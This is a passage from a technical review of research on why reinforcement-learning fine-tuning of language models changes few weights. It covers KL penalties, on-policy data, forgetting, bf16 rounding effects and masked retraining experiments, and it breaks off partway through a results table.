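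The GRPO pair is good evidence that the penalty doesn't cause sparsity. It doesn't show whether the penalty shortens the update or keeps the outputs closer to the original model's, because a small update can double in length, which roughly quadruples its KL divergence, without changing any more weights. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report the update's length or the KL divergence for either run. They also don't report β, the penalty's coefficient, so the penalty may have been too weak to have much effect.

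Zhu and colleagues tracked the KL divergence during a DAPO run without a KL penalty and found that it rose steadily. They argue that clipping the probability ratio still restrained the run. PPO, GRPO and DAPO all compare each token's probability with its probability under the model that generated the current batch of answers. Once the ratio has moved past a set limit, moving it further no longer improves the objective. This restrains each round of updates, but the model can still drift a long way over many rounds. Without a matching run that used the penalty, we can't tell how much lower the penalty would have kept the divergence.

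*Retaining by Doing* tested the KL penalty's effect on forgetting by training Llama and Qwen models using GRPO with β = 0.05 and with β = 0. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in both cases, except for Llama models trained on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

That similarity is not very surprising, because the penalty was weak. The reward in these runs was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In the formula for the ideal policy, β = 0.05 then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e²⁰, about 485 million. At that optimum, a model that originally solved a problem one time in ten would almost never fail. A penalty this weak hardly changes the optimum, so removing it should make little difference. At β = 1, the multiplier would be only 2.7, and the same model's ideal success rate would be 23%. These experiments show that developers can do without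 a weak penalty, but a strong one could still limit how far both the outputs and the weights move.

The penalty may also matter more in RLHF, where the reward comes from a learned model that makes mistakes that training can exploit. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem is harder to exploit, so the penalty has less to prevent. Shenfeld and colleagues mention that practitioners had already seen KL regularization reduce forgetting in RLHF.

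### Training on answers the model might have written

Mukherjee and colleagues think the main cause of sparsity is in-distribution data, which is text the current model would be likely to produce. Reinforcement learning usually uses such data because the model writes its own training answers, while SFT usually doesn't because its answers come from people or another model.

Some runs used SFT on a model's own answers to separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm. In rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a check discards the wrong ones. Ordinary SFT then trains the model on the rest, without a reinforcement learning objective or a KL penalty. RAFT++ repeats this process, collecting new answers as the model improves. Other runs used DPO on answers that the starting model would have been unlikely to write.

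| Model | Method | In-distribution data | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SFT with rejection sampling | Yes | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RAFT++ | Yes | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-DPO (Tülu 3) | DPO | Yes | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | SFT | No | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | DPO | No | 6.8% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | DPO | No | 7.7% |

The figures in the paper's text and table differ slightly. The text gives about 90.0% for rejection sampling and 6.8% for Zephyr, while the table lists 91.2% and 7.7%, and gives 6.8% for a Llama model trained with DPO. These differences are too small to affect the argument.

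The rejection-sampling result is the most informative because it shows that SFT can produce a sparser update than most reinforcement learning runs do. A plausible explanation is that the model trains on its own answers. If it trained on all of them, without filtering, the expected gradient would be exactly zero, because the gradients from individual answers would cancel on average. Filtering out wrong answers leaves a consistent gradient only where correct and incorrect answers differ. Training on another author's text, by contrast, consistently moves the weights towards every habit in which that author differs from the model, including wording unrelated to the task.

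The comparisons in the table aren't closely matched, though. Zephyr and Tülu have different starting models, developers and data, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge sometimes using public checkpoints because fully controlled runs cost too much. In-distribution data also can't be the only factor, given the two Qwen results. RAFT++ keeps its answers closer to the current model than a single round of rejection sampling does, but it changed about 31% of the weights, compared with 9% for rejection sampling. A longer run might explain the difference.

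One of their own experiments is evidence against the idea that fewer weights change when the training data is closer to what the starting model would write. They trained Tülu-3 8B SFT with DPO twice, once on the Tülu preference data and once on answers to mathematics problems from the PRIME project. Training on the Tülu data, which they class as in-distribution for this model, left 63.3% of the weights unchanged. Training on the PRIME data, which came from a different project's models, left 85.4% unchanged. But both runs made one pass through their data, so they took different numbers of steps if the datasets differed in size. Also, no one measured how likely the starting model was to write either set of answers.

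The 63.3% is well below the 81.4% for the released Tülu DPO model, although both runs started from the same model and used the Tülu preference data. Mukherjee and colleagues used a batch size of 32 in this experiment, compared with 128 in another of their DPO experiments, and smaller batches mean more updates per pass through the data. This 18-point difference on the same data suggests that optimizer settings deserve as much attention as the source of the answers.

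### How long training lasts

The number of updates matters, but training often changes the same weights again rather than new ones. In the PRIME run whose share of unchanged weights settled near 80%, Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 successive checkpoints and found that about 7% of the weights changed between each one and the next. If training had picked that 7% at random each time, roughly three quarters of the weights would have changed at some point over the 20 intervals. Only about 28% did, and 8% of all weights had changed but returned to their starting values by the end.

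The same weights were therefore changing repeatedly, about five times each on average. The count of changed weights can level off while the weights keep moving and the model keeps learning, because a weight that has already changed can move further without affecting the count.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that duration matters mostly early in training, because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's update stayed sparse over more than 20 times as many steps as PRIME's. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since the two long ProRL runs produced much denser updates. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is also a far larger model trained with a different learning rate, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of duration. The PRIME run does isolate that effect, but only for one training recipe.

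### Reinforcement learning and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues examined the model's outputs. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of models with SFT or GRPO on the same prompts, without a KL penalty. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. To see what each model had forgotten, they tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering subjects such as common sense, general knowledge and programming.

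Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate and other settings for GRPO and SFT, then compared the best trade-offs between new and old tasks that each method could achieve. Comparing two single runs could have favoured whichever method had the better settings. As accuracy on the new task rose under GRPO, performance on the old benchmarks hardly changed. SFT improved the new task only when performance on the old ones fell, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp drop. On the chemistry task, larger models with 7 or 14 billion parameters had no better trade-off under SFT than one with 3 billion. The study also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with SFT when a 7-billion-parameter robot model learned to pick up a can.

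GRPO also changed the model's internal representations less than SFT did. Shenfeld and colleagues took models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task, fed them random Wikipedia paragraphs, and measured how closely each model preserved the starting model's pattern of similarities between paragraphs. On a scale where 1 means no change from the starting model, GRPO scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56.

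#### A small task with many right answers

Language models are too expensive to train thousands of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues studied forgetting in a small, three-layer network. They first trained it on two tasks together, using 500 images for each. One task was to recognize items of clothing, and the other was to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so for a picture of a 6, any even digit was correct. They then trained the network further on parity alone and measured how much of the clothing task it forgot.

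Many policies score perfectly on this task, but their KL divergences from the starting model vary widely. Suppose that for some even digit the starting model gives each even label a probability of 16% and each odd label 4%. A policy that gives each even label 20% scores perfectly, and its KL divergence from the starting model, in the direction that the RLHF penalty uses, is 0.22 nats. Policies that split their answers evenly between 0 and 4 or always answer 0 also score perfectly, but their divergences are 1.14 and 1.83 nats, respectively.

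The SFT runs specified which correct labels the network had to learn. In one version, even digits were labeled 0 and odd digits 1. In another, even digits were labeled 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. The reinforcement learning runs rewarded any label of the correct parity, so the network could settle on whichever perfect policy it reached first. It ended up closer to the starting model in KL divergence than the SFT networks did, and it forgot less of the clothing task.

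Shenfeld and colleagues tested what predicts forgetting using about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints from partway through training. For each candidate measure, they fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting from that measure. The curve's R² is the fraction of the variation in forgetting that it accounts for.

| Measure of change from the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL, averaged over the starting network's outputs | 0.96 |
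| KL, averaged over the tuned network's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in hidden activations, Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
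| Change in hidden activations, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |

All the output measures used inputs from the parity task, so the network's behaviour on digits predicted how much it would forget about clothing. Some networks moved a long way in weight space without forgetting much, and others forgot a good deal after a small move. The plain Frobenius norm isn't on the list, but the other weight measures give little reason to expect it to predict forgetting well.

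The Fisher-weighted distance explained only 58% of the variation, which is surprisingly low. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the Fisher matrix from inputs to the old task, so for small updates this distance should track how far the outputs on that task moved. The low score suggests that many of these updates were too large for the approximation to hold, or that the calculation simplified the matrix too much.

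Sparsity and rank have no scores because neither could be used to predict forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision instead of bf16, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same. All the methods produced full-rank updates, so rank didn't distinguish models that forgot a lot from those that forgot little. This result covers only exact rank, so effective rank might still predict forgetting.

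The fit was looser in the language models, at 0.71, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy. Even a good fit wouldn't show that KL causes forgetting, because both tend to grow as a model trains for longer, so they changed the target that SFT aimed for. In the digit task, they worked out the perfect policy closest to the starting network, the one that gives each even label 20% in the example above, and trained on labels drawn from it. This led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. Forgetting depended on the policy that the data led to, and a fixed dataset could lead to one near the starting network.

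#### On-policy data or wrong answers

Two differences between SFT and GRPO could explain why GRPO moves the model less in KL. GRPO trains on-policy, using answers the current model has just written, and it also learns from wrong answers by making them less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues note that Lai and colleagues (2025) attribute the effect to the wrong answers. To decide between the explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry task with four methods that cover every combination of the two differences.

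| Method | Source of answers | Learns from wrong answers | Retention of old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes | Better |
| 1–0 Reinforce | Current model | No | Better |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Worse |
| SFT | Other models | No | Worse |

The two on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy at a much smaller KL divergence. This is among the best-controlled results on the subject because 1–0 Reinforce differs from SFT on correct answers only in that the current model keeps generating new ones. That change removed most of SFT's disadvantage.

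In this comparison, SimPO moved the outputs much further than GRPO did, even though released SimPO models have sparse updates. The two findings don't conflict, because the training data differed, but the sparsity of the released models doesn't by itself show that their outputs stayed close to the starting model's.

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the pattern. When answers are either right or wrong, a policy-gradient step moves the model towards its own correct answers, in the proportions in which it already gives them. Among all policies that are always right, the one nearest to the starting model keeps those proportions. Its KL divergence from the starting model is −log p, where p is the starting model's success rate. That is 1.4 nats for a problem the model already solves 25% of the time, and 4.6 nats for one it solves 1% of the time.

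Repeated on-policy steps provably converge on this nearest policy if the available policies form an exponential family and each step fits its target closely enough. The policies a neural network can represent don't generally form such a family, so the proof describes a tendency and doesn't guarantee the result for a real model. The result agrees with the arithmetic on weak penalties, where the ideal policy under the KL penalty also approaches this nearest policy as β approaches zero.

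### A replication, and a puzzle

*Retaining by Doing* confirms the main finding with different models and tasks. Its experiments used four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each learned instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, and the tests of forgetting included mathematics and safety. GRPO improved performance on the new task without a noticeable loss elsewhere, while SFT on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model caused more forgetting.

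The experiments also included SFT on correct answers written by the starting model. This still caused significantly more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. That is puzzling because, in the theory above, those answers are samples from the nearest perfect policy, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting, as it did in the digit task.

A likely reason is that SFT trains on a fixed sample of answers and keeps raising their probability even after the model gives correct answers in the right proportions, so the model gradually memorizes them. Consistent with this, *Retaining by Doing* found that collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially. The answers therefore need to come from a fairly recent version of the model, but not necessarily the current one.

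This also shows why we can't infer from a sparse update that a model has kept its old abilities. Rejection sampling left about 91% of the weights unchanged in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiment, and it is nearly the same method as SFT on the model's own correct answers. The results don't contradict each other, because the models and settings differed.

A simulation in *Retaining by Doing* suggests that the advantage of on-policy data depends on the starting model. The simulation represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate peaks in a probability distribution. When the model had only one peak, which training could move or stretch, on-policy training forgot slightly more than SFT, losing 0.70 of the overlap with the old peak compared with 0.64 for SFT. When the model had two peaks, on-policy training moved one to the new task and left the other largely in place, while SFT lost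 0.12 of the overlap. A language model can already do many things, so the two-peak case is probably closer to reality, but nobody has measured such peaks in a real model.

### What rotating a layer can show

The starting weights are another possible explanation. Zhu and colleagues base this on the two scrambled layers of Qwen3-4B, where the overlap with a normal run fell to chance level.

In both layers they rotated the attention mechanism's value and output matrices, which has no effect on the output because the two matrices undo each other's change. Let C be the information that the attention heads gather, W_O the output matrix and R a rotation, so that RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Rotating the value matrix turns C into CR, and rotating the output matrix turns W_O into W_O R. The layer's output is then

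CR(W_O R)ᵀ = CRRᵀW_Oᵀ = CW_Oᵀ

which is the same as before.

The experiment rules out explanations in which the architecture or the training software always favours certain positions in a matrix. But the overlap would fall even if the rotation made no real difference to training. Under plain gradient descent, the update to a rotated matrix is the original update, rotated in the same way. It has the same norm, the same singular values and the same effect on the outputs, but its large entries are in different places. Adam adjusts each weight separately, so this is only approximately true for real training runs. So the network may have followed nearly the same path as before, described in different coordinates.

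The test therefore shows much more about where the weights change than about how much they change. Zhu and colleagues report the overlap for the rotated layers, but not whether those layers' updates became larger, denser or more disruptive. Pretrained geometry could still plausibly explain why updates are small, since a well-trained network may need only a small weight change to produce a new behaviour. Testing this would require making the starting model worse, or at least different in function, and measuring whether its weights then had to move further.

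### Learning rate as a rival explanation

The learning rate is the hardest factor to separate from the others. When Zhu and colleagues raised it in a reinforcement learning run, most of the sparsity disappeared, a far larger effect than Mukherjee and colleagues saw when they removed the KL penalty. The in-distribution comparisons don't hold the learning rate constant across models, so it could account for some of the difference between 91% and 7%.

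Using the same learning rate for every method wouldn't fully solve the problem. In *Retaining by Doing*, SFT on the model's own answers forgot less when the rate fell from 0.0001 to 0.00001, but it also failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. Matching the learning rates may therefore mean comparing a trained model with an undertrained one, and the methods may need different rates to reach the same accuracy.

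Shenfeld and colleagues handle differences in learning rate better than the other studies here. They tried SFT at rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 and GRPO at rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, then compared the best results from each. Because the ranges overlap, a lower learning rate is unlikely to explain GRPO's smaller KL divergence and milder forgetting. The GRPO rates are also at least ten times the 0.000001 that Zhu and colleagues used in most of their runs, so GRPO's advantage doesn't depend on the tiny steps common in reinforcement learning.

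On-policy data is the best-supported explanation for small changes in the outputs. The evidence that it also makes updates sparse is weaker, because learning rate, batch size and training duration all affect how many weights change, and nobody has held them constant while changing only the data. There is even less evidence about the norm of the update. None of these experiments shows how the norm changes when only the KL penalty changes, a comparison that would test whether KL regularization keeps a model's weights near their starting values.

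## How number formats make updates look sparse

The learning rate affects the number of changed weights so strongly because that number depends on rounding. Training software usually calculates updates in a precise number format, then rounds the weights to a coarser one before running the model. An update can therefore change nearly every weight but leave most of the rounded values unchanged.

### From a gradient to a stored weight

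Each training step starts with a gradient, which gives the rate at which the objective changes as each weight changes. The optimizer, usually Adam, turns gradients into steps. For a single weight, the size of the step is

|Δw| = α · |m| / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

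The division cancels the overall size of the gradients, which is why clipping them has so little effect. A weight whose gradient has been 0.00001 at every step moves by almost exactly α, just like one whose gradient has been 0.01. A weight that barely affects the objective can therefore move as far as an important one. Steps shrink when gradients keep changing sign, because positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v.

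Miahi and Belilovsky prove that, with Adam's default settings, the step can't exceed 10α. The latest gradient has a weight of 0.1 in m and 0.001 in v, and older gradients count for relatively more in v, so each gradient's weight in v is at least a hundredth of its weight in m. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so v is always at least a hundredth of m², which gives the limit. To produce big steps, they gave Adam 100,000 near-zero gradients followed by a run of large ones, and the largest step was only 6.57α.

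The trainer adds the step to a 32-bit master copy of the weight. Near 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000000002 apart, so a step of 0.000003 changes the master copy. The trainer then rounds the master weight to the nearest bf16 value, which the model uses to compute its next outputs. The range of numbers that round to the same bf16 value is called that value's rounding cell.

Suppose a weight starts at 0.0200195, the bf16 value closest to 0.02, and every step adds 0.000003. The weight has to move 0.000061, half the gap between neighbouring bf16 values, before it rounds to a different value.

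| Steps taken | Master weight (32-bit) | Stored weight (bf16) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200195 | 0.0200195 |
| 1 | 0.0200225 | 0.0200195 |
| 20 | 0.0200795 | 0.0200195 |
| 21 | 0.0200825 | 0.0201416 |
| 61 | 0.0202025 | 0.0201416 |
| 62 | 0.0202055 | 0.0202637 |

For 20 steps, the model behaves exactly as if this weight had not moved. At step 21, the stored value jumps by 0.000122, about twice as far as the master weight has moved. The next jump takes another 41 steps because the master weight must now cross a whole cell instead of half.

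Smaller weights change sooner. A weight near 0.001 changes after two steps in the same direction, while one near 0.3 needs 326. The learning rate matters just as much. A weight near 0.02 changes after 13 steps in one direction at a learning rate of 0.000005, the rate for the Tülu-3 8B SFT run, but needs 123 at 0.0000005, the median for the released RL and preference-trained models with published rates.

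Some trainers save memory by keeping the weights only in bf16. The weight in the example would then never change, because rounding would erase each update before the next step.

### What changes in a single step

Miahi and Belilovsky measured these effects in five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on competition mathematics using GRPO for 400 steps, with a learning rate of 0.000003 and four random seeds. After every step, they compared the bf16 weights with those from the previous step.

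On average, about 99% of the weights kept the same bf16 value from one step to the next, and more than 98% did even in the steps that changed the most weights. The stored values stayed the same even though about 99% of the gradients were non-zero.

The sizes of the weights explain most of this. A single step of size α changes a weight at the centre of its cell only if the weight is smaller than about 256α, or 0.00077 at this learning rate. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in these models are larger than that. The median weight is between 0.010 and 0.018, depending on the model.

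An appendix to the paper describes the main runs as pure bf16, a setting that permanently loses small updates. Miahi and Belilovsky therefore also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 32-bit master weights, so that small updates could add up. More than 99.4% of its weights still kept the same bf16 value at each training step.

That share is higher than steps of size α would produce. If master weights were spread evenly within their cells and always moved by α, a weight of this model's median size would change in about 2.5% of steps. The observed rate, averaged over weights of all sizes, was below 0.6%. Miahi and Belilovsky expect the ratio of |m| to √v to be close to 1 in ordinary training, though they didn't measure it. If a weight's gradients were pure noise, the typical ratio would be only about 0.23, so noisy gradients would help explain the low rate of change. The starting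 position would also help explain it, because a model loaded from a bf16 file begins with every master weight at the centre of its cell.

As Miahi and Belilovsky raised the learning rate from zero to its full value over the first 20 training steps, the share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100% to about 98%. It then settled between 99% and 99.5%. They attribute the recovery to Adam's running averages, which take time to adjust when gradients grow. In separate runs, higher learning rates also left fewer weights unchanged.

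The age of the training answers mattered less. When the model generated new answers only once every 32 steps, more than 98.5% of weights still kept their value at each step. This kind of sparsity therefore does not require fresh on-policy data, although answers from 31 steps earlier are probably still close to what the current model would write.

Sparsity per step differs from sparsity over a whole run, which was between 36% and 92% for the RL models that Zhu and colleagues examined. If each step changed a new random 1% of the weights, about 28% would have changed after 32 steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found that fewer than 3% differed between checkpoints 32 steps apart, so most changes repeat or reverse earlier ones, as in the PRIME run.

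Large reinforcement learning systems can save bandwidth by not resending unchanged values. In these systems, one group of machines trains the model while another generates answers, so the trainer has to keep sending out new weights. Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the changed bf16 values of a 7-billion-parameter model, which reduced each update from 14 GB to 108 MB. The receiving machines reconstructed the trainer's bf16 weights exactly. The sparsity is therefore real in the bf16 weights used to generate answers, but it is a poor guide to how the master weights changed.

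### Did training reach the unchanged weights?

Mukherjee and colleagues interpret the unchanged weights differently. They describe the 72% of weights that never changed in their PRIME run as untouched throughout training, and say that the 8% that changed and later returned to their original values received non-zero gradients that cancelled out. This wording implies that the untouched weights received no gradient.

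Comparing their bf16 checkpoints can't establish that, because a weight with no gradient looks the same as one whose master copy changed but still rounds to the same bf16 value.

Raising the learning rate or storing weights more precisely can distinguish these cases, because a weight whose gradient is always zero stays unchanged either way. The sparsity largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate and when Shenfeld and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision. Both results are evidence against zero gradients as the cause, although Zhu and colleagues don't report what share of weights remained unchanged.

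*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides later, more direct evidence. It compared the 32-bit master weights and the bf16 weights of the same model, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, before and after every update that the trainer sent to the machines generating answers. Across five kinds of reinforcement learning, including GRPO, DAPO and training as a software agent, between 99.4% and 99.7% of the master weights changed at each update, but only 0.6% to 0.7% of the bf16 weights did.

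They also compared several number formats in a GRPO run.

| Format | Stored fraction bits | Weights changed per update |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 23 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 10 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

Fewer weights appear to change in coarser formats. The bf16 pattern also holds in larger models, with 8 to 671 billion parameters, where at least 98% of weights stayed the same in each update. In the largest model, that share soon exceeded 99.5%.

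These results make it very unlikely that most unchanged weights received no gradient. But the 32-bit count treats a change of one part in a million the same as a change of 10%, and Adam takes normal-sized steps even on unimportant weights. So although a dense 32-bit update shows that training moved nearly all the weights, it doesn't show that the new behaviour depends on all of them.

### Why the same weights keep changing

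Zhu and colleagues accept that bf16 makes sparsity more visible but argue that precision alone can't explain it. Their training software keeps Adam's running averages and the accumulated gradients in 32 bits. They conclude that sparsity also requires a consistent bias in which weights reinforcement learning changes, which would explain why separate runs from the same starting model tend to change the same ones.

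The first part of this argument is sound for runs with 32-bit master weights. Zhu and colleagues usually trained at a learning rate of 0.000001, in one case for 320 steps. A weight that moved steadily in one direction would end 0.00032 from its starting value, about five times the distance a weight near 0.02 needs to leave its rounding cell. If such a weight looks unchanged after rounding, most of its steps must have cancelled out, and rounding hides only the small movement that remains.

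However, ordinary noise can also make steps cancel. Suppose a weight's gradients are random and favour neither direction. Its typical distance from the start after 320 steps is then about α√320, or 0.000018. The chance that its stored value has changed depends heavily on its size:

| Starting weight | Movement needed to leave the cell | Chance of a different stored value after 320 steps |
|---|---|---|
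| 0.001 | 0.000004 | 83% |
| 0.005 | 0.000015 | 39% |
| 0.01 | 0.000031 | 9% |
| 0.02 | 0.000061 | under 0.1% |

In this simplified calculation, training favours no part of the network, yet only the small weights change. That alone would make separate runs overlap in which weights they change.

Hu and colleagues found that by the tenth update of a single run, between 72% and 77% of the changed positions in a typical weight matrix had already changed in an earlier update, compared with about 6% if positions were chosen at random. They explain this pattern with Zhu and colleagues' theory, but say that they borrowed the theory, so their measurements don't test it independently. Repeated changes to small weights would produce a similar pattern.

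Zhu and colleagues' own analysis suggests that a weight's size has a considerable effect. Many of the principal weights that reinforcement learning changed were also small, and excluding small weights reduced the overlap between the updates and the principal weights even further. A fairer test of their theory would compare weights of similar size, because these need similar movements before their stored values change. Comparing the 32-bit updates directly would avoid the problem. If the largest movements still fell in the same places across runs, rounding could not be the reason.

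Rounding alone also doesn't explain why SFT changes more weights than reinforcement learning, since both usually store the resulting weights in bf16. SFT must be moving the master weights further, through a higher learning rate, more steps, or gradients that point more consistently in one direction.

### Rounding a blended model

Interpolation often produces weights that fall between two bf16 values, and saving the blended model in bf16 rounds each weight to the nearest one. The effects described here follow from arithmetic and are not measurements of real blended models.

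The weight that moved by one gap went from 0.0200195 to 0.0201416. Interpolating with a coefficient of η = 0.3 gives 0.0200561, which rounds back to the old value. With η = 0.7, the result is 0.0201050, which rounds up to the tuned value. The stored weight therefore switches from the old value to the tuned one as η passes 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two are equally close, and the standard rule picks the one whose last stored bit is zero, which is the old value for this weight but the tuned value for others.

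Weights that moved further follow the intended interpolation more closely. The table shows the share of each weight's update that remains after rounding, assuming that the representable values between the original and updated weight are evenly spaced.

| Distance between the two models | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.6 | η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gap | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 gaps | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
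| 4 gaps | 0% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 20 gaps | 10% | 30% | 60% | 90% |

Rounding to bf16 shifts a weight by at most about 0.4% of its size, far less than SFT moved the weights of Olmo-3, so it is a minor problem for large updates. But the DPO and reinforcement learning updates that Shiromani measured were smaller than the gap between adjacent bf16 values for a typical weight. Many of the weights that changed in those stages probably moved by only one or two gaps.

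If every changed weight moved by one gap, rounding would make all blends with η below 0.5 identical to the starting model and all those above 0.5 identical to the tuned one. A real update mixes short and long moves, so the change would be more gradual, but rounding alone could still make the model's behaviour look unusually flat near both ends of the line. Such flat stretches wouldn't show that the network itself is insensitive to small changes.

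Calculating, saving and running the blend in 32 bits largely avoids this, but two bf16 checkpoints still don't record movements that stayed within a cell. If the 32-bit master weights are available and only the blend is in bf16, the weights switch at different values of η. A master weight that starts at the centre of its cell and moves 0.6 of a gap switches at η = 0.83, and one that moves 1.4 gaps first switches at η = 0.36. One that moves 0.3 of a gap looks unchanged in the tuned model but switches during extrapolation, once η passes 1.67.

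A final rounding step can also undo weight changes made by fine-tuning. In *Lost in the BF16 Cast*, Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026) studied ternary models, whose main weights can take only three values: zero and a positive and negative number of equal size. Fine-tuning adjusts a more precise hidden number behind each of these weights, and the weight changes when that number crosses a threshold. Before computing the ternary weights, the standard export software rounds the hidden numbers to bf16, which can push them back across the threshold.

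Sahai and colleagues fine-tuned the ternary model Falcon-E-1B on school mathematics at a very low learning rate and found that rounding reversed 96.3% of the changes from zero to a non-zero weight. The full export reduced accuracy from 58.8% to 0.8% when they required the trained answer format, and to 47.1% when they accepted the last number in the answer. At a learning rate 160 times higher, rounding reversed only 0.6% of these changes and the export had no detectable effect on accuracy. They chose the low rate, which is not typical for this model, to study the problem. The damage would probably be smaller in an ordinary bf16 model, because rounding there shifts a weight by at most half the gap between neighboring representable values, while in a ternary model it can set a weight to zero.

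## Experiments that allow only part of the update

Counting the changed weights doesn't show which changes a model's new behaviour depends on. Researchers can test this by preventing or removing part of the update. Some freeze many of the weights during training, some force the update to have low rank, and others train normally and then discard most of the update. If the restricted model performs as well as the full one, the missing part wasn't necessary for that performance.

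### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model normally and recorded which weights had changed by the end. They then retrained the starting model on the same data, with the same settings and number of steps, but let only those weights change. At each step they replaced the gradient g with m ⊙ g, where m has a 1 for each of those weights and a 0 for every other weight, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

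| Run | Weights that match the full run | Average score, full training | Average score, changed weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, Tülu-3 8B | 94.0% | 40.3 | 41.9 |
| PRIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 90.5% | 69.8 | 72.2 |

The DPO scores are averages over five tests of logic, legal reasoning, science and mathematics. The PRIME scores come from MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the frozen weights play little part in training, and that retraining the other weights produces the same accuracy and nearly the same model.

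Most of the agreement between the weights was guaranteed, because the restricted run froze the weights that the full run had left at their starting values. Mukherjee and colleagues don't give the sparsity of these particular runs, but in the released Tülu-3 8B DPO model, training left 81.4% of the weights unchanged. If their own run was similarly sparse, the starting model would match the fully trained one at about 81% of weights before any DPO, and the restricted run raised this to 94%. Roughly two thirds of the weights that were free to move would then have ended within 0.00001 of their values in the full run. For PRIME, the same estimate gives about 59%, based on the 77.0% of weights that training left unchanged in the released model.

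Rounding is another reason to expect a close match. The DPO run used mixed precision, so freezing a weight has no effect if its master copy would never have moved far enough to change its rounded value. Freezing makes a difference only for weights whose rounded value changes during the full run and returns to where it started by the end. These were about 8% of all weights in the PRIME run whose checkpoints Mukherjee and colleagues followed. The experiment confirms that the visible changes are enough to produce the new behaviour, but this result was to be expected.

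The higher scores of the restricted models are weak evidence that freezing helps. The difference on MATH500 is 12 problems, and a score near 70% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. Mukherjee and colleagues also don't report how the starting models scored on these tests, so we can't tell what share of the improvement the restricted models recovered. If DPO barely changed a model's score on legal reasoning, for example, a restricted model could easily match the fully trained one on that test.

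### What a tolerance of 0.0001 can show

Mukherjee and colleagues add that the restricted and full models are "100% identical" at a tolerance of 0.0001, ten times the usual one. To judge that result, we need to know what share of the starting model's weights already match the full model's at that tolerance. Their appendix lists the share of unchanged weights only for tolerances up to 0.00001, but that share can rise quickly as the tolerance grows. In a SimPO model built on Mistral, it went from 64% at 0.000001 to 91% at 0.00001.

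This tolerance, like the usual one, is stricter for large weights than for small ones. Between 0.0156 and 0.031, neighbouring stored values are 0.00012 apart, so any change fails. A weight just below 0.0156 can move to the next stored value and still pass, and one near 0.001 can move by 13 stored values. Small weights account for many of the changes at the low learning rates used in these runs.

Shiromani's figures for the OLMo-2 DPO stage, where 52% of the stored weights changed, allow a rough estimate of how many weights moved by more than 0.0001. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the root-mean-square change of 0.12% is 0.000024. At most 6% of the changed weights, or 3% of all weights, can then have moved by more than 0.0001, because a larger share would raise the root-mean-square change above 0.000024. Even before any training, at least 97% of the starting model's weights would therefore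 count as identical to the tuned model's at that threshold.

OLMo-2 is a different and smaller model than the ones Mukherjee and colleagues trained, so the figure is only a guide. But it means agreement at 0.0001 is very weak evidence that two runs reached the same solution. It would be more informative to divide the distance between the two trained models by the distance the full run moved from the starting model. This ratio would be near zero if restricted training reproduced the update, and near one if it ended as far from the fully trained model as the starting model is. A second full run with the same seed would also help by showing how much two nominally identical runs differ.

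### Choosing the weights before training

A mask taken from a finished run can't show whether those weights were special, because another set might have worked just as well. Zhu and colleagues chose their masks from the starting model alone. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on mathematics with DAPO, allowing only the principal half of the weights to move, only the non-principal half, only the weights of small magnitude, or all weights that were non-principal or small. As a control, they also trained a random set with the same number of weights in each layer as the last of these. The scores average four mathematics benchmarks, and the shares exclude the embedding and output layers.

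| Weights free to move | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
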